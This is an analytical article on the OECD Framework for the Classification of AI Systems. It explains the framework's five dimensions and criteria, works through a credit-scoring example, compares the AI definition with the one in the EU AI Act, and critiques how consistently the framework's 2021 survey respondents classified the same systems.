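# The OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems as a risk-assessment tool

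## What the framework is for and how it follows from the OECD definition of AI

The OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems is a structured set of questions for describing an artificial intelligence (AI) system in terms that matter to public policy. The answers record who uses the system and whom it affects, what sector it runs in, what data it takes in, what kind of model it contains and what it does with the results. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote the framework for policy makers, regulators and legislators. The full report, OECD (2022), is No. 323 in the OECD Digital Economy Papers series. The framework produces a description of the system. Assigning a risk score or risk level takes a further step, which the OECD hoped the description would inform.

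### The OECD and its AI Principles

The OECD, founded in 1961, is a forum where governments compare policies and try to agree on common standards. It has 38 member countries, including the United States, Japan and much of Europe, and the European Union takes part in its work. Its Council can adopt Decisions, which are binding on members, and non-binding Recommendations. A government that adheres to a Recommendation makes a political commitment, and the others expect it to do its best to follow it.

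Ministers adopted the AI Principles on 22 May 2019 as the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019) reports that 42 countries adopted them. Two staff members from the center, which is based at Harvard, sat on the drafting group.

Five of the ten OECD AI Principles apply to anyone with an active role in building, deploying or operating AI: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The other five are advice to governments on research investment, the data and computing that AI depends on, the policy environment, skills and the labour market, and international co-operation.

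The principles apply to every AI system, so they are hard to act on directly. A regulator who wants systems to be safe and fair still has to work out which systems raise which problems. In a post announcing the framework, the OECD compared a virtual assistant, a self-driving vehicle and an algorithm that recommends videos to children, which have few risks in common. Facial recognition is an even better example, because the same technology secures a phone in one setting and threatens civil liberties in another.

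Governments also had a more practical motive, since many favoured "risk-based" regulation, which concentrates oversight on the systems that need it and spares the rest. The European Commission had called for such rules in a February 2020 white paper. Applying them requires a way to sort systems, and it helps if different countries sort by the same features.

### How the OECD made it

In February 2020 the OECD launched a network of AI experts from government, business, universities and civil society, and one of its working groups began work on the classification. More than 60 people took part. The chairs were Marko Grobelnik of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. The OECD thanks several European Commission officials and Elham Tabassi of the US National Institute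 of Standards and Technology (NIST) for their contributions. The Commission and NIST were then working on their own approaches to AI risk.

The group put a draft (OECD, 2021) out for public consultation until 30 June 2021, along with an online survey in which people could try the framework on a real system. The draft had four dimensions, and the group later split the first, "Context", in two. It also removed the draft's worked example of how to turn a classification into a risk score. The OECD published the final version (OECD, 2022) on 22 February 2022.

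### From a picture of an AI system to five dimensions

The framework's dimensions come from an older diagram of how an AI system works. In 2019, the expert group that prepared the AI Principles set out a common understanding of what an AI system is in the OECD paper *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*. In that account, a system perceives an environment through data supplied by machines or people, abstracts those perceptions into a model, and uses the model to produce options for outcomes. The resulting actions change the environment.

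The framework follows the same path with fewer stops. The OECD merged the collecting of data with the data itself, and merged outcomes with the actions that follow from them. The model stayed as it was. The environment became the draft's "Context" dimension and then, in the final version, two dimensions. That gives five:

- People & Planet covers the system's users, the other people and organisations it affects ("impacted stakeholders"), their freedom to opt out, and possible effects on human rights, well-being, work and the natural environment.
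- Economic Context covers the sector and business function in which an organisation runs the system, how widely it does so, and whether essential services depend on it.
- Data & Input covers the data or expert knowledge from which the model builds its representation of the world, including where that material came from and who has rights in it.
- AI Model covers the representation itself: its technical type, how developers built it and how it is used.
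- Task & Output covers what the system does, such as recognition or forecasting, and how far it acts on its own results.

Each dimension also has its own set of responsible people, which helps establish who is accountable. Data collectors and processors belong to Data & Input, developers and modellers to AI Model, system integrators to Task & Output, and system operators to Economic Context. People & Planet includes users and everyone else the system affects.

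The underlying definition of an AI system is general enough that the same five dimensions fit both a neural network and an expert system built on rules written by specialists. The OECD calls the dimensions "independent, orthogonal units that affect one another", which is not quite coherent. A more workable reading is that users can answer the questions under each dimension separately but should interpret the answers together. The OECD's own example is data collected for one purpose and reused for another, where the data and the task may each be fine but unsuited to each other.

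### In the lab and in the field

The framework applies to AI systems both "in the lab" (conception and development, before deployment) and "in the field" (use and evolution after deployment). All five dimensions apply in the field, but only Data & Input, AI Model and Task & Output apply in the lab, because an undeployed system has no actual users or sector yet. The OECD links the lab stage to checks before release and the field stage to checks after it.

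The same question can have different answers at different stages of a system's life. Training data may be static and anonymous, while the data that the running system takes in is live and personal. A deployed system can also gain users, spread to new places or acquire capabilities as its operator adds data. The OECD therefore expects a system's classification to change over time, so a completed classification should include a date and, ideally, the stage it describes.

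### The definition before and after 2022

The OECD's definition of an AI system has changed since the framework came out, and the framework has not changed with it.

The OECD's 2019 Recommendation defined an AI system as a machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems used the 2019 expert group's longer description, with two changes. It dropped the word "decisions", on the grounds that decisions are made by the humans who create an AI system and not by the system itself. It also replaced "interpret" with "use" in the phrase about what a system does with its models, to avoid confusion with "model interpretability", which means whether people can understand a model.

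The second edit only tidies the wording, but the first takes a substantive and debatable position. At the top of the framework's "action autonomy" scale, a system acts on its output with no human involved. It is hard to say how that differs from making a decision, other than a wish to keep responsibility with people. The OECD's governments did not follow the experts on this point, and the Recommendation still includes "decisions".

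On 8 November 2023 the Council adopted a new definition, to keep the text technically accurate and to take account of generative AI. The OECD lists five aims behind the edits:

- to make clear that a system's objectives may be explicit or implicit;
- to bring out the role of input, which humans or machines may provide;
- to cover generative systems, by adding "content" to the list of outputs;
- to replace "real" environments with "physical" ones, for clarity and to match other international texts;
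- to reflect the fact that some systems go on evolving after their design and deployment.

The wish to match other texts owed much to the European Union's negotiations at the time over its AI Act, the law that now regulates AI across the bloc. In March 2023 the European Parliament had settled on a definition that was in effect the OECD's, according to the trade outlet Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition*. Article 3(1) of the final Act, in force since August 2024, largely repeats the OECD's revised definition. The table sets the three texts side by side, with the Act's wording from the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

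| Element | Framework, 2022 | OECD Recommendation, November 2023 | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" | Same as 2023 |
| Objectives | "for a given set of objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Same as 2023 |
| From input to output | Perceives environments, abstracts them into models, uses the models | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same as 2023 |
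| Outputs | "recommendations, predictions or other outcomes" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Same as 2023 |
| Effect | "influencing the environment" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Same as 2023 |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
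| Adaptiveness | Absent | Systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

The current OECD and Act definitions differ only on autonomy and adaptiveness. The OECD covers both in a separate closing sentence about how systems vary. The Act includes them in the definition itself, and for autonomy it uses the older OECD phrase, which also appears in the framework.

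The placement has some legal weight. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, treat autonomy as a necessary condition for being an AI system and adaptiveness as optional because of the word "may". Little autonomy is required, since a system that needs a person to type in its input still qualifies if it generates the output by itself. The framework's action autonomy is different because it concerns what happens after the output exists. A system that leaves every action to a human would score "none" on the framework's scale and could still be an AI system under the EU AI Act.

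The Commission, citing a 2024 OECD memorandum on the new definition, also divides a system's life into a "building" phase and a "use" phase, which correspond closely to the lab and the field. An element of the definition need not be present in both phases. The Commission interprets inferring "how to generate outputs" as referring to the building phase, when developers use machine learning or encoded knowledge to derive how the system works.

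The framework and the Act do not cover exactly the same systems, however. The framework counts statistical approaches to learning and inference among AI techniques without much qualification. The European Commission excludes some simple statistical systems, for instance those that use linear or logistic regression to speed up established optimisation methods. A user could therefore fill in the whole framework for a system to which the Act does not apply.

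The framework seems not to have been revised since the 2022 report, although it was expected to need regular review. In August 2026, the OECD page presenting it still offered only that report. The lack of a revision seems to matter little in practice, because "other outcomes" is loose enough to include generated text and images, and one of the report's worked examples is GPT-3, OpenAI's text-generating model of 2020. The references to the AI Principles are also slightly out of date, because a further revision in May 2024 reworked several principles and moved the passage on risk management under accountability. Newer OECD work tends to start from the definition. For example, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (OECD, 2026) maps the features of AI agents onto the definition's elements. The OECD says the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations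 also use the definition.

### Five uses, and the gap between describing and assessing

The OECD had five uses in mind:

1. Promoting a common understanding of AI, so that governments and others can identify the features that matter and fit policies to particular applications.
2. Informing registries or inventories of algorithms and automated decision systems, which several jurisdictions were building.
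3. Supporting more detailed frameworks for single sectors. Two British health bodies, the medicines regulator MHRA and the institute NICE, were already adapting the framework to help triage technologies for assessment.
4. Supporting risk assessment, as the basis for a later risk-assessment framework and for a common way of reporting AI incidents.
5. Supporting risk management, by informing related work on mitigation, compliance and enforcement.

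The first three uses need only a description of a system, which the framework already provides. The last two depend on work that the OECD had not yet done. The OECD's wording tends to obscure this, because its page introduces the framework as a help in assessing "the opportunities and risks" of different systems. A reader could easily expect it to produce a judgment about each system.

The AI Act defines risk, according to the European Commission page, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A classification includes neither. It can record that a credit-scoring system affects consumers and that its outputs might raise issues of discrimination, but separate evidence is needed to establish how often the system wrongly turns someone down and how badly that harms the person. The OECD acknowledges in a note to its human-rights checklist that a risk-assessment framework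 would usually add likelihood, impact and mitigation measures.

A year before the final report, the OECD stated in its consultation draft that a user could map a classification to a basic risk assessment "without requiring additional input", and illustrated this with a scheme that added up the features pointing to higher or lower risk. In the final report, the OECD omits the scheme and claims only that the classification could be useful for assessing risk when "augmented by information on governance and risk mitigation processes".

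The framework leaves out that additional information. It does not address the governance of a company, an institution or an individual system, and it does not cover mitigation, compliance or enforcement. Two banks that buy the same credit-scoring model and use it on similar customers could therefore end up with almost identical classifications, even if one tests the model for bias every month and has staff with the authority to switch it off, while the other never checks it after installing it.

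## Classifying a system, step by step

Classifying a system means answering the framework's 37 questions, or criteria, starting with the people the system affects and ending with what it does with its results. A two-page summary from the OECD (2022) lists all of them and works well as a blank form. The full report adds the answer options, notes after most criteria on the relevant AI Principles, and a worked example that classifies a system for scoring loan applicants.

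The notes cite the ten Principles by number. The first five cover well-being (1.1); human rights, fairness and privacy (1.2); transparency and explainability (1.3); robustness, security and safety (1.4); and accountability (1.5). The other five are for governments and cover research investment (2.1), data and computing (2.2), the policy environment (2.3), jobs and skills (2.4) and international co-operation (2.5).

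### Choosing what to classify

The person classifying a system must first choose one application of it, because the OECD designed the framework mainly for systems used in a particular project. A creative-writing tool built on GPT-3 needs a different classification from a tool that uses GPT-3 to give medical advice.

In the credit-scoring example, the system takes in data on people's profiles and on whether they repaid past loans, along with rules that people wrote, and produces a score that the bank uses to grant or refuse a loan. The OECD leaves three of its answers open as dependent on context, presumably because the example doesn't specify a bank or loan product. A real classification should start with a few lines that state who runs the system, which loans it is used for, and whether an employee sees the score before the applicant gets an answer.

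Thirteen of the 37 criteria are conditional. The OECD prints them in curly brackets, and users should answer them only where objective and consistent information is available. Some of the information may be a trade secret, some concerns technical details of the model, and some does not exist in the early stages of deployment. The OECD also made criteria conditional because people's answers to some of them varied a lot when they tried out the draft in 2021. It assumed that these criteria required in-depth knowledge of the application.

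The OECD draft divided the criteria into "core" and "optional" ones. Criticality, business model and effects on well-being were optional in the draft but are part of the basic set in the final version. Including well-being is a little surprising, because the OECD itself gives it as an example of something hard to assess early on.

### People & Planet: 6 criteria

The system's users and the people it affects can answer these questions. In the example, the user is the bank employee who runs the score, and the impacted stakeholders are consumers and the bank.

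The first criterion is the users' competency:

- an amateur has no training;
- a trained practitioner has some training in using this particular system but is not an AI expert;
- an AI expert has specific training and knowledge of how AI works in the application;
- "other" covers everyone else.

The OECD classifies the bank employee as an amateur. It links users' competency to accountability (Principle 1.5), transparency (1.3) and safety (1.4). An employee without training would have difficulty spotting a wrong score or explaining a correct one to the applicant.

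The options for impacted stakeholders are workers, consumers, businesses, government agencies, researchers, and children or other vulnerable or marginalised groups. The answer matters for transparency (1.3) and for regulation, since existing law often already protects certain groups, such as consumers.

Optionality and redress has four possible answers:

- people cannot opt out of the system's output;
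- they can opt out;
- they can challenge or correct the output;
- they can reverse it afterwards.

For credit scoring, the answer is that people cannot opt out. The OECD words the options in terms of "users", but the answer only makes sense for the applicant, because the bank employee is not the one who needs to opt out. The scale also mixes avoiding an output with contesting it, and an applicant who cannot avoid a credit score may still be able to contest it. A thorough answer would add whether someone can challenge a refusal, which the example leaves out. The OECD attaches no Principle to this criterion, but Principle 1.3 is the obvious one, since its current wording calls for those who build and run AI to give people the information they need to challenge an output that harms them.

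The next two criteria are checklists. The one for human rights and democratic values has nine entries:

- liberty and personal security;
- bodily, mental and moral integrity;
- free speech, and the freedom to gather and form groups;
- freedom of belief, religious or otherwise;
- the rule of law;
- equality and non-discrimination;
- social and economic rights;
- the quality of democratic institutions;
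- property.

There are also lines for society-wide risks and for anything else. The user marks each entry "no impact" or "outcome-dependent". "Outcome-dependent" means only that the system's output could affect the right, for better or worse.

The OECD marks four entries for credit scoring: the rule of law, equality and non-discrimination, property, and social and economic rights. A possible impact on rights makes transparency and accountability (1.3 and 1.5) more important. High-stakes uses often need formal arrangements, such as disclosure of the AI's role, human involvement and an appeals process. The OECD adds that people broadly agree an AI output, such as a credit score, should not be the only decisive factor in a decision that significantly affects someone's life.

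The final checklist has no separate entry for privacy. The OECD draft had one, which it marked as relevant to credit scoring. Anyone classifying a system that handles personal data should therefore add privacy under "other".

The well-being checklist works the same way. It covers health, housing, income and wealth, job quality, the environment, social connections, civic engagement, education and work-life balance, with extra lines for society-wide effects and for how long an impact lasts. The OECD links it mainly to Principle 1.1. For credit scoring, the OECD marks every area except housing and income. This is probably a mistake, since the draft marked only those two.

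The last criterion, displacement potential (2.4), is conditional and concerns jobs. The potential is high where the system performs tasks with clearly defined processes and outputs. It is low where the work involves new situations, dealing with people or handling irregular objects, and nonexistent where humans could not do the task with the same accuracy or at the same scale. The OECD answers that the potential depends on the deployment, although it lists credit analysts among the occupations with high-potential tasks.

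### Economic Context: 6 criteria

The system's operator has these answers because it plans, runs and monitors the system. In the OECD example, the operator is probably the bank's information technology department.

The OECD classifies the sector using the 21 sections of the International Standard Industrial Classification, a United Nations scheme that makes the answers comparable with economic statistics. Credit scoring belongs to Section K, financial and insurance activities. The sector has a particularly strong bearing on economic and social benefits (1.1) and on jobs (2.4), but this general link gives little information about finance. The OECD draft was more helpful because it included a table, based on a survey of experts, showing how much each Principle matters in each sector. For finance, the experts rated four as "very relevant": fairness and human rights, transparency, safety, and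 the regulatory environment. The final report omits the table.

The business function matters because the same technique can have different consequences in different parts of an organisation. A company may use a forecasting algorithm to plan deliveries or to help choose whom to hire. Credit scoring counts as sales and customer service. The business model, here for-profit, suggests what the operator wants the system to maximise.

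Criticality is more important for risk. The OECD calls an activity critical if its disruption would seriously affect people's health, safety or security, essential services, or economic and social prosperity. A system can qualify through either of two tests:

- It runs in a critical sector or infrastructure, such as energy, transport, water, health, digital infrastructure or finance.
- It performs a critical function whatever its sector, such as running elections, maintaining supply chains, enforcing the law, providing medical care or supporting the financial system.

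The first test is too broad to use mechanically. A bank is in a critical sector, but the OECD says that its software for tracking employees' working hours is not critical. It helps to ask what would happen if the system stopped. The OECD does treat credit scoring as critical. *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), the OECD's slides from the framework's launch, gives the availability of financial services and inclusion as the grounds. Principle 1.4 is at stake because people depend on a critical system to keep working and to withstand attacks.

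Breadth of deployment has four levels:

- a pilot project;
- narrow deployment, for example in one company or one small region;
- broad deployment, for example across one sector in different countries;
- widespread deployment, across countries and sectors.

The OECD's answer is "broad", which suits a scoring product used by many lenders better than it suits one bank's own system. The criterion is meant to reflect the number of people affected, but its levels are based on the number of companies, countries and sectors. The system of a bank with ten million customers could therefore be rated "narrow", so it helps to record the number of people affected next to the level.

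Technical maturity, the conditional criterion, uses a nine-level scale adapted from NASA. Credit scoring is at level 9, a finished system in real operation.

### Data & Input: 9 criteria

Data collectors and processors can answer these questions because they gather, clean and label the data, check its quality and document it. A careful user of the framework answers most of the questions twice, once for the training data and once for the data the system receives in use.

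A regulator can use the provenance of data to judge how aware people are that they are supplying it. The OECD distinguishes expert input, data that people knowingly provide, data from observing them, synthetic data, and data derived from other data. The credit-scoring system uses all of these except synthetic data. Experts supply the rules, applicants provide personal information, and the system also uses observed payment history and derived data such as existing credit ratings. Awareness and consent are privacy matters (1.2), and an applicant who fills in a form may not think of everyday payments as part of the application.

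The criterion on rights sorts data into proprietary, public and personal. These categories can overlap, as with credit data, which are both personal and proprietary. Proprietary data can make a system harder to explain (1.3) or to check for bias (1.2), and personal data raise issues of privacy and fairness (1.2).

If the data are personal, the next question is how easily someone could trace them to an individual. The OECD takes five categories from an international standard:

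- Identified data point unambiguously to a specific person.
- Pseudonymised data have aliases in place of identifiers, and only the party that assigned the aliases can reasonably reverse them.
- Unlinked pseudonymised data have lost that link for good, so even that party cannot reasonably restore it.
- Anonymised data have randomised or generalised attributes, which gives reasonable confidence that nobody can identify a person from them, even with the help of other data.
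- Aggregated data are statistics on enough people that no individual's attributes show.

The credit-scoring system must use identified data to score a named applicant. This raises the privacy risk and the need for legal and technical protection (1.2). Removing names would not eliminate this risk, because AI systems can infer personal characteristics from indirect evidence such as location or purchases.

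Four of the nine criteria are conditional, and one of these, data quality and appropriateness, is worth answering whenever someone can. It covers whether the data suit the purpose, represent the population, form a large enough sample, and are reasonably complete and free of errors. It bears on fairness (1.2), because a model can make errors about groups that its data misrepresent, and on robustness (1.4). For credit scoring, the OECD answers "appropriate data" but "quality unknown". This is the most important gap in the example because the same classification marks a possible impact on non-discrimination.

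### AI Model: 11 criteria

Developers and modellers have these answers, so a bank that bought its scoring system may have to get them from the supplier. The first criterion is therefore whether detailed, some or no information about the model is available.

The model's type most affects whether anyone can explain a refusal. Symbolic models apply rules that people wrote, statistical models find patterns in data, and hybrid models do both. Rules are often easy to follow, while the mathematical relationships inside a neural network can be impossible for a person to understand. The credit-scoring model is a hybrid, built from data and "augmented by human-encoded knowledge", so one part may be easy to explain (1.3) and another difficult.

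Two criteria apply only to machine learning. One distinguishes central training from federated training, which leaves the data on separate devices or servers and so helps with privacy. The other is evolution in the field, for which the OECD gives three options:

- The model does not evolve during operation. It learned from a fixed set of data.
- It evolves through active interaction, by acting on its environment and learning from the results, as when a robot arm practises picking up a cup. This includes uncontrolled learning.
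- It evolves through passive interaction, by adapting to a continuous stream of data that it cannot affect, such as stock prices.

Credit scoring is classified as passive interaction, although the scores shape the data to some extent because a lender only sees repayments on the loans it grants. A model that changes in use can behave in unforeseen ways or get worse as conditions change. The OECD links this to safety and robustness (1.4) and to accountability (1.5), since pre-release tests become a less reliable guide to the model as it changes.

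The conditional criterion on development and maintenance helps establish who should manage the risk. If a developer supplies one universal model to many customers, the developer is usually best placed to manage most of it. If customers can retrain the model, much of the responsibility moves to whoever retrains it. If the developer tailors a model to one customer's data, most of the responsibility stays with the developer. The OECD calls this "context-dependent" for credit scoring, but a bank should be able to tell from its contract which arrangement applies.

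The final criterion, transparency and explainability (1.3), is whether people are told, in terms they can understand, that they are dealing with an AI system and how it reached its result. The answer in the example is again "context-dependent". This is one of the most important of the 37 answers for an applicant who wants to contest a refusal.

### Task & Output: 5 criteria

These questions can be answered by the system integrators, who put the system into operation and check that it works with the bank's existing software. The first question is which tasks the system performs. The OECD lists seven, plus "other", and a system can perform several.

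| Task | What the system does | Main policy concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Sorts images, sound, text or other data into categories | Bias; human rights where it recognises people (1.2); attacks (1.4) |
| Event detection | Finds patterns and outliers, such as possible fraud | Monitoring of individuals (1.2) |
| Forecasting | Predicts future outcomes from past and present behaviour | Need for a human in the loop (1.5) |
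| Personalisation | Builds a profile of a person and adapts to it | Self-determination and echo chambers (1.2) |
| Interaction support | Interprets and creates content for exchanges between people and machines | Privacy (1.2); disclosure that a machine is answering (1.3) |
| Goal-driven optimisation | Finds the best solution for a set goal | Human oversight (1.5); drift if the goal is badly specified |
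| Reasoning with knowledge structures | Infers new outcomes through modelling and simulation | Mostly benefits, from comparing scenarios (1.1) |

Credit scoring combines forecasting, because it predicts whether someone will repay, with reasoning with knowledge structures.

Action autonomy is about what happens to the result. The scale comes from aviation research and has four levels:

- None ("human support"): the system cannot act on its output, and a person uses or ignores it at will.
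- Low ("human-in-the-loop"): the system acts if a person agrees.
- Medium ("human-on-the-loop"): the system acts unless a person vetoes it.
- High ("human-out-of-the-loop"): the system acts without human involvement.

The report rates the system's autonomy as "low", while the OECD launch slides rate it as "medium". At the low level, a refusal takes effect only if the employee approves it, whereas at the medium level it takes effect unless the employee intervenes, which a busy employee could easily fail to do. The OECD's main concern is high autonomy in critical functions or where human rights are at risk (1.2). Credit scoring meets both conditions, so each increase in autonomy matters more than it would for a system that recommends films.

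The OECD also asks for the core application area, such as computer vision or robotics. It classifies credit scoring under human language technologies, although "automation and/or optimisation", which includes forecasting, looks like a better fit. A conditional criterion is whether industry standards or other methods exist for evaluating the output. Such standards or methods exist for credit scoring, which helps with accountability (1.5) and safety (1.4).

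### The completed example

The table brings together the OECD answers, including those to the more technical criteria.

| Dimension | Who holds the answers | Basic criteria | Conditional criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| People & Planet | Users and affected people | Amateur users; consumers and the bank affected; no opt-out; possible impact on four entries for rights and seven for well-being | Job displacement depends on context |
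| Economic Context | Operator | Finance; sales and customer service; for-profit; critical; broad deployment | Maturity level 9 of 9 |
| Data & Input | Data collectors and processors | Collected by people and machines; expert, provided, observed and derived; static, periodically updated and real-time; personal and proprietary; identified | Structured; standard format; small or medium scale; appropriate, but quality unknown |
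| AI Model | Developers and modellers | Information available; hybrid; built from data and human knowledge; evolves passively; trained centrally; explainability depends on context | Proprietary; makes predictions, not new content; "yes" to whether it has one model or several; maintenance depends on context; deterministic |
| Task & Output | System integrators | Forecasting and reasoning; low autonomy; human language technologies | Combines several tasks; evaluation methods exist |

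### When to classify again

A classification goes out of date as the system changes, so a bank should repeat it after steps such as extending a pilot to other countries, adding a new source of data on applicants, or letting refusals go out automatically unless an employee objects. Each of these directly changes one or two answers, but the bank should check the others too. Automatic refusals, for example, change the level of autonomy and make it more urgent to know whether applicants can challenge the result.

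A model that evolves in use is harder to track because its behaviour can shift without anyone at the bank deciding to change it. The OECD sets no interval for repeating a classification. The operator is already responsible for monitoring the system, so it is the natural party to set one. The system should also be reclassified whenever monitoring shows that the scores have started to drift.

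## How consistently people classify the same system

A common description is useful only if different people describe the same system in roughly the same way. The OECD tested this with the online survey that accompanied its June 2021 consultation.

### The test

The OECD received over 850 surveys, but people left about 700 of them unfinished, even though the OECD had estimated that the survey would take only 5 to 15 minutes. The published results come from 151 complete classifications of seven systems:

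- C-CORE, which finds icebergs in satellite images (7 respondents);
- CASTER, which predicts harmful interactions between drugs (10);
- Face Image Quality, which scores how reliable a photo is for facial recognition (12);
- a voice assistant (17);
- a credit-scoring system (26);
- AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program (28);
- a recommendation engine for online shopping (51).

Another 18 people classified a system of their own choice, so nobody can compare their answers. The respondents were volunteers, many from ministries, universities and technology companies. Most presumably knew the systems only from the outside, so the test measures agreement among informed outsiders. A bank's own staff might classify its systems more consistently because they can look up the answers.

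For each criterion and system, the OECD calculated the share of respondents who gave the same answer, then averaged the shares over the seven systems. For questions with two possible answers, it rated consistency "high" if over 75% agreed and "medium" if over 66% did. For questions with three, the thresholds were 65% and 50%.

The different thresholds partly allow for the number of options, but the percentages are not corrected for chance. If people split evenly, a question with two answers scores 50% and one with three scores 33%. Data format, with two answers, scored 66%, which is 32% of the way from an even split to full agreement. Displacement potential, with three answers, scored slightly lower at 64%, but that is 46% of the way.

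Small groups inflate the scores further. If seven people answered a two-option question by tossing coins, the more popular answer would get 66% of the votes on average. With 51 people, it would get about 56%. The results for the iceberg detector are therefore weak evidence.

### Results by criterion

The averages in this table are calculated from the OECD results for individual criteria, without weighting. The OECD did not publish averages by dimension.

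| Dimension | Criteria scored | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People & Planet | 6 | 70% | Optionality, 78% | Users' competency, 63% |
| Economic Context | 3 | 71% | Business model, 76% | Technical maturity, 68% |
| Data & Input | 9 | 66% | Identifiability, 85% | Data quality, 52% |
| AI Model | 3 | 65% | Generative or discriminative, 80% | Model-building, 56% |
| Task & Output | 3 | 64% | Tasks, 78% | Action autonomy, 56% |

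The average for the AI Model dimension covers only three of the dimension's 11 criteria. The OECD gives no score for the other eight, which include transparency, evolution in the field and whether the model is deterministic. Task & Output also has only three scores, and one of them is for a separate question on human involvement that the final framework merged into action autonomy.

The highest score, 85% for identifiability, is less impressive because the survey simplified the question. The OECD lists two possible survey answers, while the framework has five categories, from identified to aggregated data. Telling pseudonymised data from unlinked pseudonymised data is much harder than choosing between two answers. The survey also simplified action autonomy, with three answers instead of the framework's four, but people agreed only 56% of the time.

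When asked whether a model is generative or discriminative, 31% of respondents were uncertain or left the question blank, which suggests that the 80% agreement is only among people who felt able to choose. The share was 27% for how developers built the model and 25% for optionality, a non-technical question.

Respondents agreed more about possible effects on human rights (70%) than about whether data are structured (60%), although the second seems like a matter of fact. Their agreement doesn't show that their answers were accurate, because they may share a mistaken impression of a well-known product, and the OECD did not compare their answers with a verified classification.

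### Disagreement about credit scoring

Credit scoring did well overall, with a "high" rating on 14 of the 24 scored criteria. The iceberg detector also got 14, and the recommendation engine got four. But credit scoring got a "low" rating on eight criteria, including criticality, action autonomy and human involvement, which is as many as the recommendation engine got.

A "low" rating on criticality means no more than 66% of respondents gave the same answer. If all 26 answered, at least nine disagreed with the majority on whether credit scoring affects critical functions. No more than half of respondents gave the same answer on autonomy.

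Criticality and autonomy are probably the two worst criteria to disagree about, because the OECD is most concerned about high autonomy in critical functions. One respondent could describe a critical system that rejects applicants by itself, and another a non-critical tool that helps an employee. These descriptions of the same product would lead to very different decisions about how closely to supervise the bank.

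The disagreement is understandable. Finance is on the framework's list of critical sectors, but a bank can usually fall back on manual checks if its scoring software fails. Autonomy is unclear because the OECD describes the system as helping to "gauge" an applicant's creditworthiness and does not specify what happens to the score. Some lenders have an employee review it, while others automate the refusal. Even the OECD rated the system's autonomy differently in its report and its launch slides. More detail about the deployment would probably settle autonomy, but criticality also needs a clearer rule.

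### What the OECD concluded and changed

The OECD drew four conclusions:

1. The framework suits specific applications better than generic systems.
2. The more specific the application, the more consistent the answers.
3. Respondents were "significantly better" at classifying People & Planet and Economic Context consistently than the more technical dimensions.
4. Technical criteria need more information than is usually available, so they attract many uncertain or blank answers.

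The second conclusion fits the ratings. The voice assistant got seven "high" ratings and the recommendation engine got four, while AlphaGo Zero and the drug-interaction system each got 11. Group size explains part of the gap, but credit scoring had more respondents than the voice assistant and got twice as many "high" ratings.

The third claim is overstated. The dimension averages differ by only four to seven percentage points, while scores within Data & Input alone range from 52% to 85%. A user of the framework learns more from each criterion's score than from the average for its dimension.

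The OECD reworded several questions and made criteria conditional where answers had been inconsistent. The published scores are for the old wording, so they do not show whether the new questions work better.

Whether a criterion is marked conditional is only loosely related to its score. Seven of the 13 conditional criteria have scores, which average 64%, compared with 69% for the scored criteria in the basic set. Five of those seven were already optional in the OECD draft, so only two, displacement potential and data structure, became conditional after the test. Action autonomy and model-building stayed in the basic set even though they scored 56% each.

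The OECD was right to keep autonomy in the framework, since a description that omits it would be of little use for assessing risk. But the framework needed a better question about autonomy, such as what happens between the system's output and its effect on a person, and who can stop it.

### Disputable answers from the experts

The OECD's experts also classified four systems themselves: credit scoring, AlphaGo Zero, a system for managing a factory, and GPT-3. Some of their answers are hard to reconcile with the framework's own definitions.

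In the simplest case, the OECD classifies a bank employee who uses scoring software as an "amateur". A bank would normally show its staff how to use the software, which would make them trained practitioners. Survey respondents mostly agreed with one another about these users' competency, but the OECD does not report which answer they chose.

Classifying credit scoring as a human language technology is stranger. The OECD draft left this answer open and had no option for automation or optimisation. The final version added one, but the experts still chose language. They also provisionally classified AlphaGo Zero under language technologies "and/or computer vision", although the program processes neither text nor camera images.

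The GPT-3 entry has more serious problems. The OECD classifies the model as "deterministic" and as evolving during operation through passive interaction, meaning that it adapts to incoming data. But Brown and colleagues, who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), applied it to every task without updating its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. GPT-3 will follow the pattern of a few worked examples in a prompt, but this does not change the model.

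The experts may have counted this use of examples as evolution. The framework's wording is unclear, because the criterion is called "model evolution in the field" but its first sentence describes models that acquire abilities "during the model-building process". The same confusion probably affects the classification of AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself before anyone used it. The OECD draft classified its evolution in operation as active. The final report changed this to passive, which is a worse description of learning from its own moves.

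The framework defines a deterministic model as one that generates a single outcome. Classifying GPT-3 as deterministic is partly defensible, because it calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the same input should give the same probabilities. But software usually picks the next piece at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce many different texts. Brown and colleagues used this variation to test the model for bias, generating 800 outputs per prompt. The OECD links the deterministic criterion to testing and reproducibility. A tester who trusted the GPT-3 entry might run each prompt once and miss a harmful answer that appears one time in fifty.

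The entry is also inconsistent about the model's type. It lists the type as statistical but describes the model as built from data "augmented by human-encoded knowledge", which the framework treats as a feature of hybrid models. Survey respondents also had trouble with this criterion, and the experts' answers suggest that lack of information was only part of the reason.

### General-purpose models

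GPT-3 was not among the seven systems in the survey, so there is no consistency score for a general-purpose model. The OECD classifies each application separately, and it says its GPT-3 entry is for a creative-writing application, but several of the answers describe the model in general. The business function is "any", and the possible uses include business intelligence and journalism. The affected rights include protection from arbitrary sentencing, which a tool for writing stories seems unlikely to affect.

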